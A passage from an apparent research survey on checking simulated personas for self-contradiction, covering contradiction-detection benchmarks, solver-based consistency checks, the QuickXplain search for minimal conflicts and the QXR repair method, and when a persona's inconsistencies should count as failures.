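Reading the whole conversation can also help a judge understand the two statements that conflict. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, describe a checker that splits each reply into claims and tests them against a store of claims from earlier turns. They tried it on 500 dialogues, half of which contain a reply that contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. In its ordinary form, the checker sees the stored claims but not the conversation when it gives its verdict. The table compares this with a version that also sees the full dialogue, and with a plain judge that doesn't split replies into claims. The figures are F1 scores for finding contradictions, in per cent:

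| Model | Stored claims only | Claims and full dialogue | Plain judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Adding the dialogue raised F1 by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and by 61.2 for GPT-5, whose recall went from 15.2% to 86.4%. The dataset's contradictions are between a reply and an earlier turn, so they aren't joint contradictions. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says their brother "lives out of town" and later that he "lives in the city". As isolated claims, these could describe two brothers, but the conversation shows there is only one.

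The design of the checker may also explain part of GPT-5's improvement. Lewis and colleagues built it for assistants that answer from documents, and it discards claims it labels as lacking evidence. These dialogues have no documents. If GPT-5 applied that label strictly, the checker would have discarded a speaker's first statement before the second one contradicted it.

As a plain judge, Llama flagged nearly every dialogue and had an F1 of 67.0. That is barely better than flagging all of them, which would give 66.7 because half the dialogues were contradictory.

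Weaker judge models did better when they had the list of claims as well as the dialogue. Without the list, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 72.7 to 50.0, while GPT-5's fell by only one point. Someone checking a persona with a weaker model should probably give it both the transcript and a list of the persona's claims so far.

Giving a model more text doesn't always reduce false alarms, though. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) planted contradictions in the personnel policies of a local government and a university. They gave Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick whole policy documents and asked them to find every contradiction within each document. The models found more than 90% of the planted contradictions, but their precision was below 14%, with seven or eight false contradictions reported for every real one.

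The researchers did much better when they first selected pairs of clauses that might conflict, then checked each pair along with the five clauses before and after each clause. For the local government's policies, adding these neighbouring clauses cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5, while the number of real contradictions it found fell only from 81 to 76 out of 100. For the university's policies, false alarms fell from 29 to 6 without reducing the number of real contradictions found. A general rule often seems to contradict a clause elsewhere until one reads the exception in the next sentence.

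Song and colleagues used a different task, which may explain why their result looks like the opposite of this one. They asked for one verdict on a short list of simple statements, while Sami and colleagues asked for a list of contradictions in a long document. A model asked for such a list may report contradictions even when there are none. Sami and colleagues' test also contains only conflicts between two clauses, so it could not show the main advantage of reading the whole document at once.

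An evaluator doesn't have to choose between pairs and the entire transcript. He and colleagues, for instance, ask a judge about selected subsets.

### Conflicts that take several steps

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) comes closer to testing joint contradictions. It takes small networks of facts from Wikidata, a public database, alters some of the facts, and turns the original and altered versions into two short passages. In a single-hop conflict, one altered fact directly contradicts the original. In a multi-hop conflict, two or three facts from the altered passage contradict the original only when combined. In one example, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains Novo Jardim. The altered facts are that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. The three claims can't all be true, assuming that bordering states don't overlap and that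 Novo Jardim lies in only one state.

The models read both passages together and had to report any conflict and quote the conflicting sentences. These are the scores for passages with exactly one conflict, in per cent:

| Model | Detected, single-hop | Detected, multi-hop | Located, single-hop | Located, multi-hop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 | 87.0 | 36.0 | 86.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 70.7 | 78.9 | 54.7 |
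| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 31.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8 | 41.0 | 48.1 | 33.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 42.7 | 23.5 | 38.8 | 12.6 |
| Average | 70.9 | 46.1 | 63.0 | 32.7 |

Models didn't always combine the facts, even with all of them in view. Their performance at locating conflicts fell by about half, a larger drop than for detecting them. In a small pilot, three people read twenty examples each, detecting 92.5% of conflicts and locating 83.3%.

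Every example contains a conflict, however, so a model that always reported one would get a perfect detection score. GPT-4o-mini's lead may partly reflect a tendency to report conflicts, and the test can't measure how many false alarms this would cause. Some of the multi-hop conflicts are also debatable. Lee and colleagues describe o1 as overcautious for answering "no conflict" in ambiguous cases, such as when one passage states that A consists of B and the other states that A has C and that B is not part of C. But both passages can be true, since a band can consist of a singer and also have a drummer. If many of the cases are like this, o1 was sometimes right to answer "no conflict".

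The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024. Lin and colleagues found in June 2025 that models trained to reason at length could be much better at noticing when a set of claims can't all be true. They gave each model contradictory directions between fictional places, with as many directions as places, and asked it to work out how two of the places relate or point out the inconsistency. GPT-4o noticed the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. Conflicts between directions are clearer than conflicts involving "has" and "consists of", which may be why o1-mini did well here when o1 did badly on multi-hop facts.

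### Conflicts spread over many claims

At its simplest, the judge's task is to decide whether the constraints in a list can all be satisfied at once. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave this task directly to twelve models in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*. Each constraint was an either/or claim with three options, like "Dana worked on Monday, or Eli didn't, or Farah did." Each variable is a separate fact that can be true or false, such as whether Dana worked on Monday.

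Most of the models leaned strongly towards answering "satisfiable". To keep them from scoring well by always answering that way, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable list with a nearly identical satisfiable one, usually by changing a single option or deleting a single constraint. A model earned credit only if it judged both lists correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" would get 50% accuracy but a paired score of zero.

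GPT-5's paired score was 0.79 with 25 variables and 0.35 with 50, where only about a fifth of the runs finished. Models without extended reasoning typically scored below 0.2 once there were 25 variables. When each constraint had two options instead of three, which also makes the problem much easier for a computer, GPT-5 stayed accurate up to 50 variables, the largest size in that test.

An interview is far less demanding than this. The impossible lists with 25 variables had roughly 90 to 100 interlocking constraints, and people don't describe their lives that way. For persona checks, the bias towards answering "satisfiable" is more worrying than the collapse at 50 variables. A judge that calls a set consistent whenever it can't see a problem will pass many impossible life stories. Instructions to prefer readings that avoid a conflict, like those given to PICon's judge, make this more likely.

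An evaluator could easily use the same pairing with the bakery transcript, giving a judge one version in which the agent left in 2019 and another in which it left in 2025. The judge would be counted as correct only if it flagged the first and passed the second. A judge that flags everything would then score no better than one that flags nothing.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests models on a harder task, writing proofs that a program can check. On the paper's mixed set of difficult problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 72% of the time, GPT-5.2 53% and Claude Opus 4.5 44%. Most of the best models were close to perfect on long chains of simple implications, but no model reached 40% on one family of counting problems.

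In a small case from that family, four people each need their own place but there are only three, the same kind of shortage as in the shift puzzles. But the model is given only nine statements, such as "person 1 has place A or place C" and "if person 1 has place A, person 2 doesn't", and has to work out the counting argument itself. Larger problems hide the shortage among many more statements. Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are good at spotting local inconsistencies and following short chains, but struggle when a contradiction emerges only from many constraints combined. Length alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because some easier families have larger problems.

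These percentages understate how often the models would give the right verdict, because a model can detect a contradiction without writing a valid proof of it. The bakery story, with four claims and two additions, also counts as a short chain and is well within what these models can handle.

### Conflicts that people only imply

Statements in a conversation often conflict in what they imply. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) studies such conflicts between a user's requests to an assistant. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip for their wife and children, then later requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show without mentioning any change of plan. Models had to label each new message as normal, an explicit revision of an earlier request, or an implicit conflict with one.

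In a test with 60 implicit conflicts, sixteen models recognised an average of 25%. Kimi K2.6 found 53%, Claude Opus 4.8 found 40%, and GPT-5.5 found 12%. The models often labelled the conflicts they missed as normal dialogue. The conversations averaged fewer than three turns, so long transcripts don't explain the misses. When the models replied to the user without instructions to look for conflicts, their replies acknowledged the problem an average of 20% of the time.

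Wang and colleagues also trained a model with only four billion parameters on synthetic examples of such conflicts, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on their full benchmark. The larger models' low scores may therefore reflect the definition of a conflict they apply more than their reasoning ability. Some parents do take their children to dinners with wine pairings, so "normal" is a defensible label for that request under the narrow definition of a contradiction.

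## How can the conflicting claims be found?

When a judge labels a fifty-claim transcript inconsistent, the evaluator still doesn't know which claims conflict or whether the judge misread one. A minimal conflict identifies the conflicting claims and is short enough for a person to check whether the judge read them correctly.

An evaluator can find the conflicting claims in two main ways. The first is to translate the claims into formal constraints and run a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. The second is to keep the claims in ordinary English and ask a judge about one subset after another until only the conflicting claims remain.

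### The bakery story as equations

Suppose the agent tells the bakery story in 2026. Let b be its year of birth, s the year it started at the bakery, e the year it left and w the number of years it worked there. The evaluator also writes down the background assumption that the agent worked there without a break, so w = e − s. After each reply, the solver receives one more constraint and tests the whole set:

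| Turn | Claim | Constraint | Result |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I was born in 1980." | b = 1980 | Possible |
| 2 | "I was thirty when I started at the bakery." | s = b + 30 | Possible, with s = 2010 |
| 3 | "I worked there fifteen years." | w = 15 | Possible, with e = 2025 |
| 4 | "I left in 2019." | e = 2019 | Impossible |

By the third turn, e can only be 1980 + 30 + 15 = 2025. The fourth claim makes the set inconsistent because it requires e to be 2019.

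Many solvers can then return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold. A core may still contain constraints that the conflict doesn't need. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) removes these with the one-at-a-time method described earlier for finding a minimal conflict. In the bakery story, every constraint in the core is needed, so the result is the four claims plus the assumption. Listing the assumption is useful because the interviewer can then ask whether the agent ever left the bakery and came back.

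The equations are too strict as they stand. Someone who started at thirty may have started in the calendar year b + 30 or b + 31, and "fifteen years", rounded to the nearest year, allows a gap of 14 to 16 calendar years. A fairer version, still assuming no break, is:

- b = 1980
- b + 30 ≤ s ≤ b + 31
- 14 ≤ e − s ≤ 16
- e = 2019

The first three lines put e between 2024 and 2027, so the story still fails.

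If the agent had said "about fifteen years", the evaluator would have to choose a wider range, perhaps 12 to 18. The earliest possible departure would then be 2022, so leaving in 2019 would still be impossible. But if the agent had said it left in 2023, reading "about fifteen" as exactly fifteen would create a false contradiction. No range is uniquely correct, and *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that ambiguous language may not correspond to any single formal statement.

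### Errors in extracting the claims

Before writing any equations, someone has to turn the conversation into claims that make sense on their own. For example, "I left in 2019" must become "the agent left the bakery in 2019". They also have to record who said what. If the interviewer asks "So you left in 2015?", that counts as the agent's claim only if the agent agrees.

Language models extract claims well from ordinary written text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims a model extracted from 15 written answers. One claim misstated its source, 13 were hard to interpret without the surrounding text, and three claims were missing from the lists. Smaller models may do worse. In 50 sets of claims from a small model trained for the task, *MedRAGChecker* (2026) found 12 sets that split one fact into several claims,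 eight that merged separate facts and three that included an invented claim. Splitting a fact does little harm to a consistency check, but an invented claim can make a consistent transcript look contradictory.

Claims are probably harder to extract from interviews than from written answers, because so much of the meaning is in the questions. In Kim and colleagues' extraction test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found only about half of what they should have.

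Missed claims hurt joint checks more than pairwise ones, because the solver can find a conflict only if every claim in it has been extracted. If an extractor has a 90% chance of finding each claim, independently of the others, it finds both claims in a conflicting pair 81% of the time but all four bakery claims only 66% of the time. With a 50% chance per claim, these figures drop to 25% and 6%.

The extractor may create a false contradiction, such as an impossible marriage, if it treats two people called Robin as one, and it will hide a real contradiction if it treats one Robin as two people. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example of a claim that linked "these technologies" to the wrong list, but the incorrect claims in that study more often contained outside knowledge or invalid inferences. In two cases, the model used to check the claims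 rejected correct ones because they combined details from several places in the text, which self-contained claims have to do.

Dates need similar care. *AI Historian* (2026) describes a system for ordering the events in historical biographies, which are closer to a persona's life story than most test material. The system identifies the people and time expressions in each sentence and marks passages that jump back in time. It then groups the material into blocks, orders them, and compares them with evidence from other biographies. Only relations that pass this check become fixed dates or limits on when something happened, and each block stays linked to its source sentences. There is rarely a second biography to compare with a persona transcript, but marking the jumps would help with answers such as "I'd already moved away by then."

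### Errors in translating them

Even a correct solver can misjudge a story if the story is mistranslated into constraints. Sarkar points out that adding a constraint can make a possible story look impossible, while dropping one can let an impossible story pass. The second error is harder to catch because it produces no conflict for anyone to inspect.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a check that needs no answer key. A model translates a statement into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A formal tool tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The paper tries this on Texas transport and wildlife law using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By a natural language inference (NLI) measure, meaning drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the test as in rules that passed.

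However, the check might miss a lost "about". If the first translation turns "about fifteen years" into w = 15, the English version may be "the agent worked there for exactly fifteen years", which becomes w = 15 again, so the formulas match even though both are wrong. It would be safer to also have someone compare the English version with the original reply.

Another option is to show the conflict to a model and ask whether it comes from the story or the translation. Sarkar tested this on 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems, 14 of which had no solution. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that the solver had found no answer, it produced false solutions to 11 of the 14, in at least one case by weakening a constraint that was really in the problem. When it was shown the minimal conflict, it produced a false solution to only one. In a persona check, the equivalent mistake would be to change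 a claim the agent really made to remove the contradiction. The benefit may be limited to models prone to this mistake, since a second model, Gemma 4 31B, gave no false solutions with either kind of feedback.

In Sarkar's tests, however, Gemma was less accurate with the solver. It solved 89.6% of the problems with the solver and this kind of feedback, but 98.7% by reasoning step by step without a solver. Its translation failures were all in one of the seven categories, duty scheduling, which requires counting how many workers cover each shift. Dates in a life story look more like the other six categories, because each claim usually links only two or three quantities. A solver may therefore work well for them, but a strong model might manage a short list of dates without one. The solver's main advantage is that its verdict is correct whenever the translation is.

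### Checking answers with a solver after every question

Salla and colleagues, discussed earlier, built a method around this kind of turn-by-turn checking. Their benchmark has 390 case files, each listing facts and rules about a subject such as a meeting schedule or an access policy. A model answers related questions about a file by labelling statements "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, "contradicted" to its opposite, and "unknown" to neither.

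After each answer, the method combines the new commitment with the case file and all earlier commitments, then runs a solver. If they can't all be true together, the solver returns a core, which is a subset of the claims that conflict. The model can then change its latest answer, weaken the commitment, or withdraw an earlier one. The method prefers repairs that keep earlier commitments unchanged. After two failed attempts, it changes the latest answer to "unknown".

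The table gives the share of question sets in which all the answers could be true together:

| Model | Direct answers | Step-by-step reasoning | Majority of 20 attempts | Solver check | Check and repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
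| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.56 to 0.94, and the other four models improved by about as much. Taking a majority vote over twenty attempts helped much less, because voting on each question separately does nothing to make the winning answers consistent with one another. It also took 2.55 to 2.75 times as long as answering directly, compared with 1.44 to 1.58 times for checking and repair.

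However, the method keeps changing answers until a solver accepts them, and the score is the share of sets that a solver accepts, so a large rise was almost guaranteed. Accuracy is a better test of whether the repairs were right, and it rose much less. DeepSeek-R1 answered 80% of questions correctly without help, 84% with step-by-step reasoning and 85% with checking and repair. For all five models, repair was one percentage point more accurate than step-by-step reasoning and one point less accurate than the majority vote.

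When the method only checks and doesn't repair, it changes an answer that causes a conflict to "unknown". In a separate test, this raised the share of consistent sets by 30 percentage points for both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. With about five questions per set, at least 6% of all answers should have changed to "unknown". But the reported share of "unknown" answers rose only from 18% to 19% for one model and stayed at 17% for the other. Salla and colleagues take the stable share as evidence that the method doesn't work by avoiding questions, but it is unclear how that share fits with the large rise in consistent sets.

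Human reviewers found that 91% to 95% of the extracted commitments were correct, depending on the type of case. The paper describes a sample of 100 cases, but the counts in its table add up to 160. Typical errors were extra variables and missing facts that took several steps to derive. This task is much easier than extracting claims from an interview, because the question supplies the statement and the model only labels it.

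### Treating a conversation as a puzzle

In *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026) work with actual task-oriented dialogues (TODs), such as one in which a customer looks for a restaurant. In their example, the database lists two Spanish restaurants and one Lebanese restaurant. The system says there are three Spanish restaurants, and when the customer asks for a cheap Spanish one, it recommends the Lebanese restaurant.

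They treat each food, area, price or number in the conversation as a blank to fill, then write rules about which values can go together. There are six kinds of rule:

- A value must be of the right type, so a cuisine can't fill a blank for an area.
- Mentions of the same thing must have the same value throughout.
- Alternatives in one sentence must differ.
- If the system says that no restaurant matches, the database must contain none.
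- If it says that some match, the database must contain at least one.
- If it gives a number, the database must contain exactly that many.

A solver looks for ways to fill in the blanks without breaking any of the rules. If the actual conversation isn't among them, the method finds the closest valid conversation and lists the differences. Here, the valid version would have "two" instead of "three", "Spanish" instead of "Lebanese", and a different restaurant name to match.

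Labruna and colleagues tested this on 108 conversations from a public dataset. They had made half of them inconsistent by changing values at random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The method classified 91.6% correctly when it used the dataset's own annotations and applied the rules to the whole conversation. Accuracy dropped to 79.0% when it applied the rules to each turn separately, and to 75.9% when it used the whole conversation but GPT-4o extracted the values.

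On 108 conversations, the first result means 99 correct answers and the last means 82. Automatic extraction therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 17, slightly more than ignoring the context did. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably extract more accurately. However, 91.6% may be an overestimate, because Labruna and colleagues had already removed about a tenth of the original conversations as faulty, partly by running the solver on them. The consistent conversations in the test may therefore be ones the solver was likely to pass.

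In a restaurant-booking conversation, as in a persona's life story, a reply can look fine in its own turn and be wrong given what came earlier. But a restaurant database records the facts, and six kinds of rule cover most of what the conversation can get wrong. The case files that Salla and colleagues used also state their facts and rules. A persona agent, by contrast, may have only a short profile, and it invents the rest as it goes along. The evaluator has to supply the background rules, which can concern anything from marriage law to the length of a surgeon's training. Rules about dates, ages and family relationships are easy to prepare in advance, so they are the best candidates for a solver.

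### Asking about one subset at a time

Using a language model as the judge avoids the translation step. The evaluator gives the model a subset of the claims, and the model outputs only whether they are consistent. A search procedure then chooses the next subset.

He and colleagues use QuickXplain, which Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, developed for explaining why a set of constraints has no solution. It works with any test that gives a yes-or-no answer, which is why a language model can take the place of the solver. Suppose a transcript contains these eight claims:

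1. "I was born in 1980."
2. "I have a dog."
3. "I was thirty when I started at the bakery."
4. "My sister is a nurse."
5. "I worked there fifteen years."
6. "I grew up by the sea."
7. "I left in 2019."
8. "I drive a red van."

Searching each half of the list separately would miss the conflict, because the bakery story has two claims in each half. QuickXplain therefore keeps claims 1 to 4 in every test while it searches the second half. Once it has found the second half's contribution to the conflict, it keeps only those claims and searches the first half:

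| Test | Claims shown to the judge | Verdict | Conclusion |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict |
| 2 | 1–4 | Consistent | It needs something from 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–6 | Consistent | It needs 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 1–7 | Inconsistent | Keep 7, discard 8 |
| 5 | 1–4, 7 | Consistent | It needs 5 or 6 |
| 6 | 1–5, 7 | Inconsistent | Keep 5, discard 6 |
| 7 | 5, 7 | Consistent | It needs something from 1–4 |
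| 8 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | Consistent | It needs 3 or 4 |
| 9 | 1–3, 5, 7 | Inconsistent | Keep 3, discard 4 |
| 10 | 3, 5, 7 | Consistent | It needs 1 or 2 |
| 11 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | Inconsistent | Keep 1, discard 2 |

The search ends with claims 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are the bakery story.

Rodler (2020) proves in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* that this always produces a minimal conflict if the verdicts are right. The table shows the main idea. Claims 5 and 7 were both necessary for a conflict even when all of claims 1 to 4 were present. Discarding claims 2 and 4 can't make them unnecessary, because removing claims can't create a conflict. Claims 6 and 8 have to be removed before the search of the first half, since otherwise the result might depend on a claim that the search had already discarded.

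QuickXplain finds one conflict at a time. In one of Rodler's examples, eight items contain two conflicts, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}, and the search returns only the first. An evaluator can look for the second by removing an item from the first and searching again. But removing item 4 eliminates both conflicts, so the new search won't find the second. An evaluator who wants to list every contradiction, rather than just repair the transcript, needs to try removing different claims.

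### How many questions this takes

The number of tests depends mostly on the size of the conflict. According to *Interactive ontology debugging* (2011), finding a conflict of k claims among s takes at most 2k(log(s/k) + 1) tests and at best log(s/k) + 2k, where the logarithm is to base 2 because the search works by halves. For a four-claim conflict like the bakery story, this gives:

| Claims in the transcript | All pairs | Removing one claim at a time | QuickXplain, best case | QuickXplain, worst case |
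|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 435 | 30 | 11 | 31 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 | 12 | 37 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 13 | 45 |

Checking all pairs takes far more tests than QuickXplain and still misses the contradiction in the bakery story. Removing one claim at a time is a stronger alternative, and for thirty claims it takes about as many tests as QuickXplain does in the worst case.

No search could do much better. He and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of questions by counting the possible groups of conflicting claims. A transcript of fifty claims has 230,300 possible groups of four, and 17 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 131,072 of them. Any method that always finds the right group must therefore sometimes ask at least 18 questions.

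An evaluator who checks the transcript after every turn already knows that the latest claim is part of any new conflict, so the search can include it in every test. In a transcript of fifty claims, checking after each new claim takes 49 tests in total, and finding the other three claims in a four-claim conflict takes at most about thirty more.

All of this assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eleven verdicts in the bakery search right only 57% of the time. A single error can lead the search to keep a claim that isn't part of the contradiction or discard one that is. The evaluator can catch many of these errors by asking the judge again about the final set, then about each version with one claim removed. For the bakery story, this takes five short questions.

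A mistake in the first test is harder to recover from, because the search never begins if the judge overlooks the conflict in the full transcript. Models have trouble combining many constraints, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found in parity problems like the chain of shift swaps. Testing subsets may not help much with this early in the search, because QuickXplain's first few subsets are large. In the bakery search, the first half of the list is the only set of four claims or fewer that the judge sees before the search has confirmed a conflict.

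### Repairing a whole set of claims

He and colleagues use QuickXplain inside a larger method called QXR, which removes claims until a judge finds the rest consistent. The judge first checks the whole set. If it finds the set inconsistent, QuickXplain locates a minimal conflict, QXR removes a claim from it, and the judge checks the remaining claims again.

A repair must remove at least one claim from every minimal conflict. Finding the smallest set of claims that does this is the minimum hitting set problem, which is known to be hard. QXR uses a greedy shortcut, repeatedly removing the claim that breaks the most conflicts found so far.

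He and colleagues compared QXR with a single request to the same model to return a consistent list of claims. They built test sets from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. The VitaminC sets contain 24 to 32 claims with two to six contradictions. The FEVER sets combine supported claims with up to eight false ones and the evidence against them. The table shows the percentage of valid claims each method kept, or its recall:

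| Model | VitaminC, one pass | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, one pass | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 80.5 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7 | 95.7 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0 | 99.0 | 82.1 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6 | 99.5 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 60.3 | 97.8 | 78.0 | 99.0 |

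He et al. conclude that models asked to repair a set in one pass delete too much. On VitaminC, for example, almost everything Sonnet 4.5 kept was valid (99.7% precision), but it threw out more than a third of the valid claims. QXR kept nearly all of them, with only slightly lower precision (97.5%).

The one-pass method looks even weaker when compared with removing no claims at all. A typical VitaminC set has 28 claims, and removing four makes it consistent. Keeping all 28 would therefore give a recall of 100%, a precision of about 86% and an F1 of about 0.92. Only GPT-OSS-120B beat that F1 in one pass, with 0.954. QXR scored between 0.960 and 0.981 with every model.

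Opus 4.6's precision on VitaminC in one pass was 65.4%, far below the 86% it could have had by keeping every claim. Deleting too much probably doesn't fully explain this result, since deleting claims at random wouldn't lower precision like this. Some of its answers may have been empty or in the wrong format and scored zero. If about a third failed this way, the rest would have had a precision of about 98% and a recall of about 86%, similar to Sonnet 3.7's. The models had to copy the full text of every claim they kept, in a specified format, whereas QXR needs only one word per test.

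The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the difference. He and colleagues say they asked for the largest consistent subset, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for facts that are "mutually consistent". A model could follow this instruction by returning ten compatible facts out of 28. They tried several other prompts, including one for step-by-step reasoning, and recall stayed well below QXR's. They didn't ask for as many facts as possible in those prompts either, and in the step-by-step one they told the model to look for pairs of facts that contradict each other.

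On FEVER, Opus 4.6 did slightly better in one pass, with an F1 of 0.989 compared with 0.964 for QXR. He et al. attribute the strong one-pass results to FEVER's simpler conflicts, and they recommend QXR mainly when direct judging is unreliable and it is important to keep valid claims. By the worst-case formula, QXR needs up to about eighty queries to find four contradictory pairs among 28 claims, while the direct method needs one.

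QXR was also tested on RAMDocs, a collection of search results that give conflicting answers to the same question. Each test set had thirty snippets and ten known conflicts. F1 rose for four of the five models, with the largest gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 0.724 to 0.863), and fell slightly for Sonnet 4.5 (from 0.882 to 0.870).

These experiments show that step-by-step search can locate contradictions accurately, but they provide little evidence about joint contradictions. Every conflict in VitaminC is a pair, so a perfect pairwise check, which He and colleagues didn't run, could have found them all with about 378 comparisons per set. Some FEVER conflicts may involve more than two claims, since the evidence against a false claim can consist of several statements, but the results don't separate these from the pairs. The judge's prompt could also make cases like the bakery story harder than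 necessary. It requires a one-word answer, so a model that doesn't reason before answering can't write down that 1980 plus 30 plus 15 is 2025.

Finding a conflict also doesn't show which of its claims is wrong. In these experiments QXR handled one conflict per round, and removing any claim in a conflict resolves it, so the greedy rule has no basis for choosing which to remove. When conflicts overlap, QXR can therefore remove more claims than necessary. If one false claim contradicts three true ones, it may remove the three true claims instead of the false one, which might partly explain why Opus did better in one pass on FEVER. He et al. suggest giving each claim a weight so that the method tends to remove less reliable claims. For a persona, the evaluator might give the highest weights to facts in the written profile and lower weights to details the agent mentioned only in passing.

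## How much should a contradiction count against a persona?

A minimal conflict shows that an agent's claims can't all be true of one person, but real people also contradict themselves. They correct themselves, change their minds, lie, and forget when things happened. An agent that stands in for a person should be free to do the same, so an evaluator has to decide which conflicts are failures before counting them.

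The clearest failure is a detail that the agent invents on the spot and that collides with what it has already said. The bakery story is one if the agent gives 2019 as its leaving date and carries on. Suppose it had said instead, "I left in 2019, so I must have been twenty-four when I started, not thirty." This is a correction. The evaluator should withdraw the old starting age and test the remaining claims again, and they now fit, because 1980 plus 24 plus 15 is 2019. Corrections still deserve a count of their own, since an agent could otherwise escape every contradiction by apologising for it. (Shil and Samui's program sets an old claim aside only when the user asked for the change, so it wouldn't excuse this one.)

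### Dating the claims

Facts also change over time. If an agent says in March that it lives in Leeds and in September that it lives in York, it has probably moved. An evaluator who records these claims as "lives in Leeds" and "lives in York" creates a false conflict. Recording them as "lived in Leeds in March" and "lived in York in September" avoids it.

Each claim therefore needs both the date the agent made it and the period it describes. These dates can also reveal a conflict. If the agent adds in September that it moved to York in January, it can't have been living in Leeds in March. An evaluator who knew only that the agent had moved at some point would miss this conflict.

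Change over time doesn't excuse every contradiction. A year of birth never changes, and the claims in the bakery story already describe fixed periods. Little changes during a one-hour interview, so this defence matters mainly for agents that talk to the same person over weeks or months.

### Changes of mind and lies

Opinions can change within an hour, and it helps to know what changed them. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 series of conversations between a user and an assistant, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a day apart. Between sessions, the user's view may stay the same, change because of new evidence, or contradict an earlier view. A fourth kind of session has no new evidence and tests whether the assistant nudges the user towards a different view. Annotators place the user's views on scales from −1 to 1 and consult a log of the new facts that came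 up.

One of their scores measures how well an assistant keeps up with a justified change in a user's view. It is 1 minus the ratio of the error in the assistant's estimate of the new view to the distance the view moved. If a user's view moves from −0.5 to 0.3 and the assistant's estimate is 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An assistant that keeps the old estimate of −0.5 scores 0.

The benchmark concerns users, but the log of evidence would be useful for personas too. A simulated patient who turns against a medicine after hearing about its side effects has changed their mind. If nothing in the log explains the change, the agent may have drifted. But people also change their minds for reasons they can't name, so it's better to ask about an unexplained change than to treat it as proof of failure.

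Abdulhai and colleagues admit that their scores can't make this distinction. They call their view of identity "narrow and static" and warn that it may penalise justified changes in tone or perspective, especially in counselling. Their simulated student is supposed to keep its stated way of learning whatever the teacher tries, and their patient's story is supposed to stay stable. They had good reason to require this, because earlier simulated students had switched to whichever style was easiest to teach. But a real student may come to like group work after a term of it, and therapy is meant to change the patient. A patient who recovers after two turns has changed too quickly, but scoring each line doesn't measure how fast a persona changes.

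Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out preferences, values and personality. They also leave out speaking style, since tone varies with the setting and an outside evaluator often can't see what style the developer specified. This prevents many false alarms, but it leaves a gap for survey researchers, who often want to study a simulated respondent's opinions.

Lies are harder to handle. Suppose a simulated patient's profile says she hides her drinking from doctors. She says she drinks only at weddings, then admits under questioning to a bottle of wine a night. A trainee doctor is supposed to discover this, so the evaluator should record the first statement as something she told the doctor rather than as a fact about her life. The lie has to be in the profile before the conversation starts, or an evaluator could explain away any contradiction as a lie. Even then, a patient who hides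 her drinking in one answer and volunteers it in the next, without being pressed, isn't behaving as her profile describes.

### How consistently do people report their own lives?

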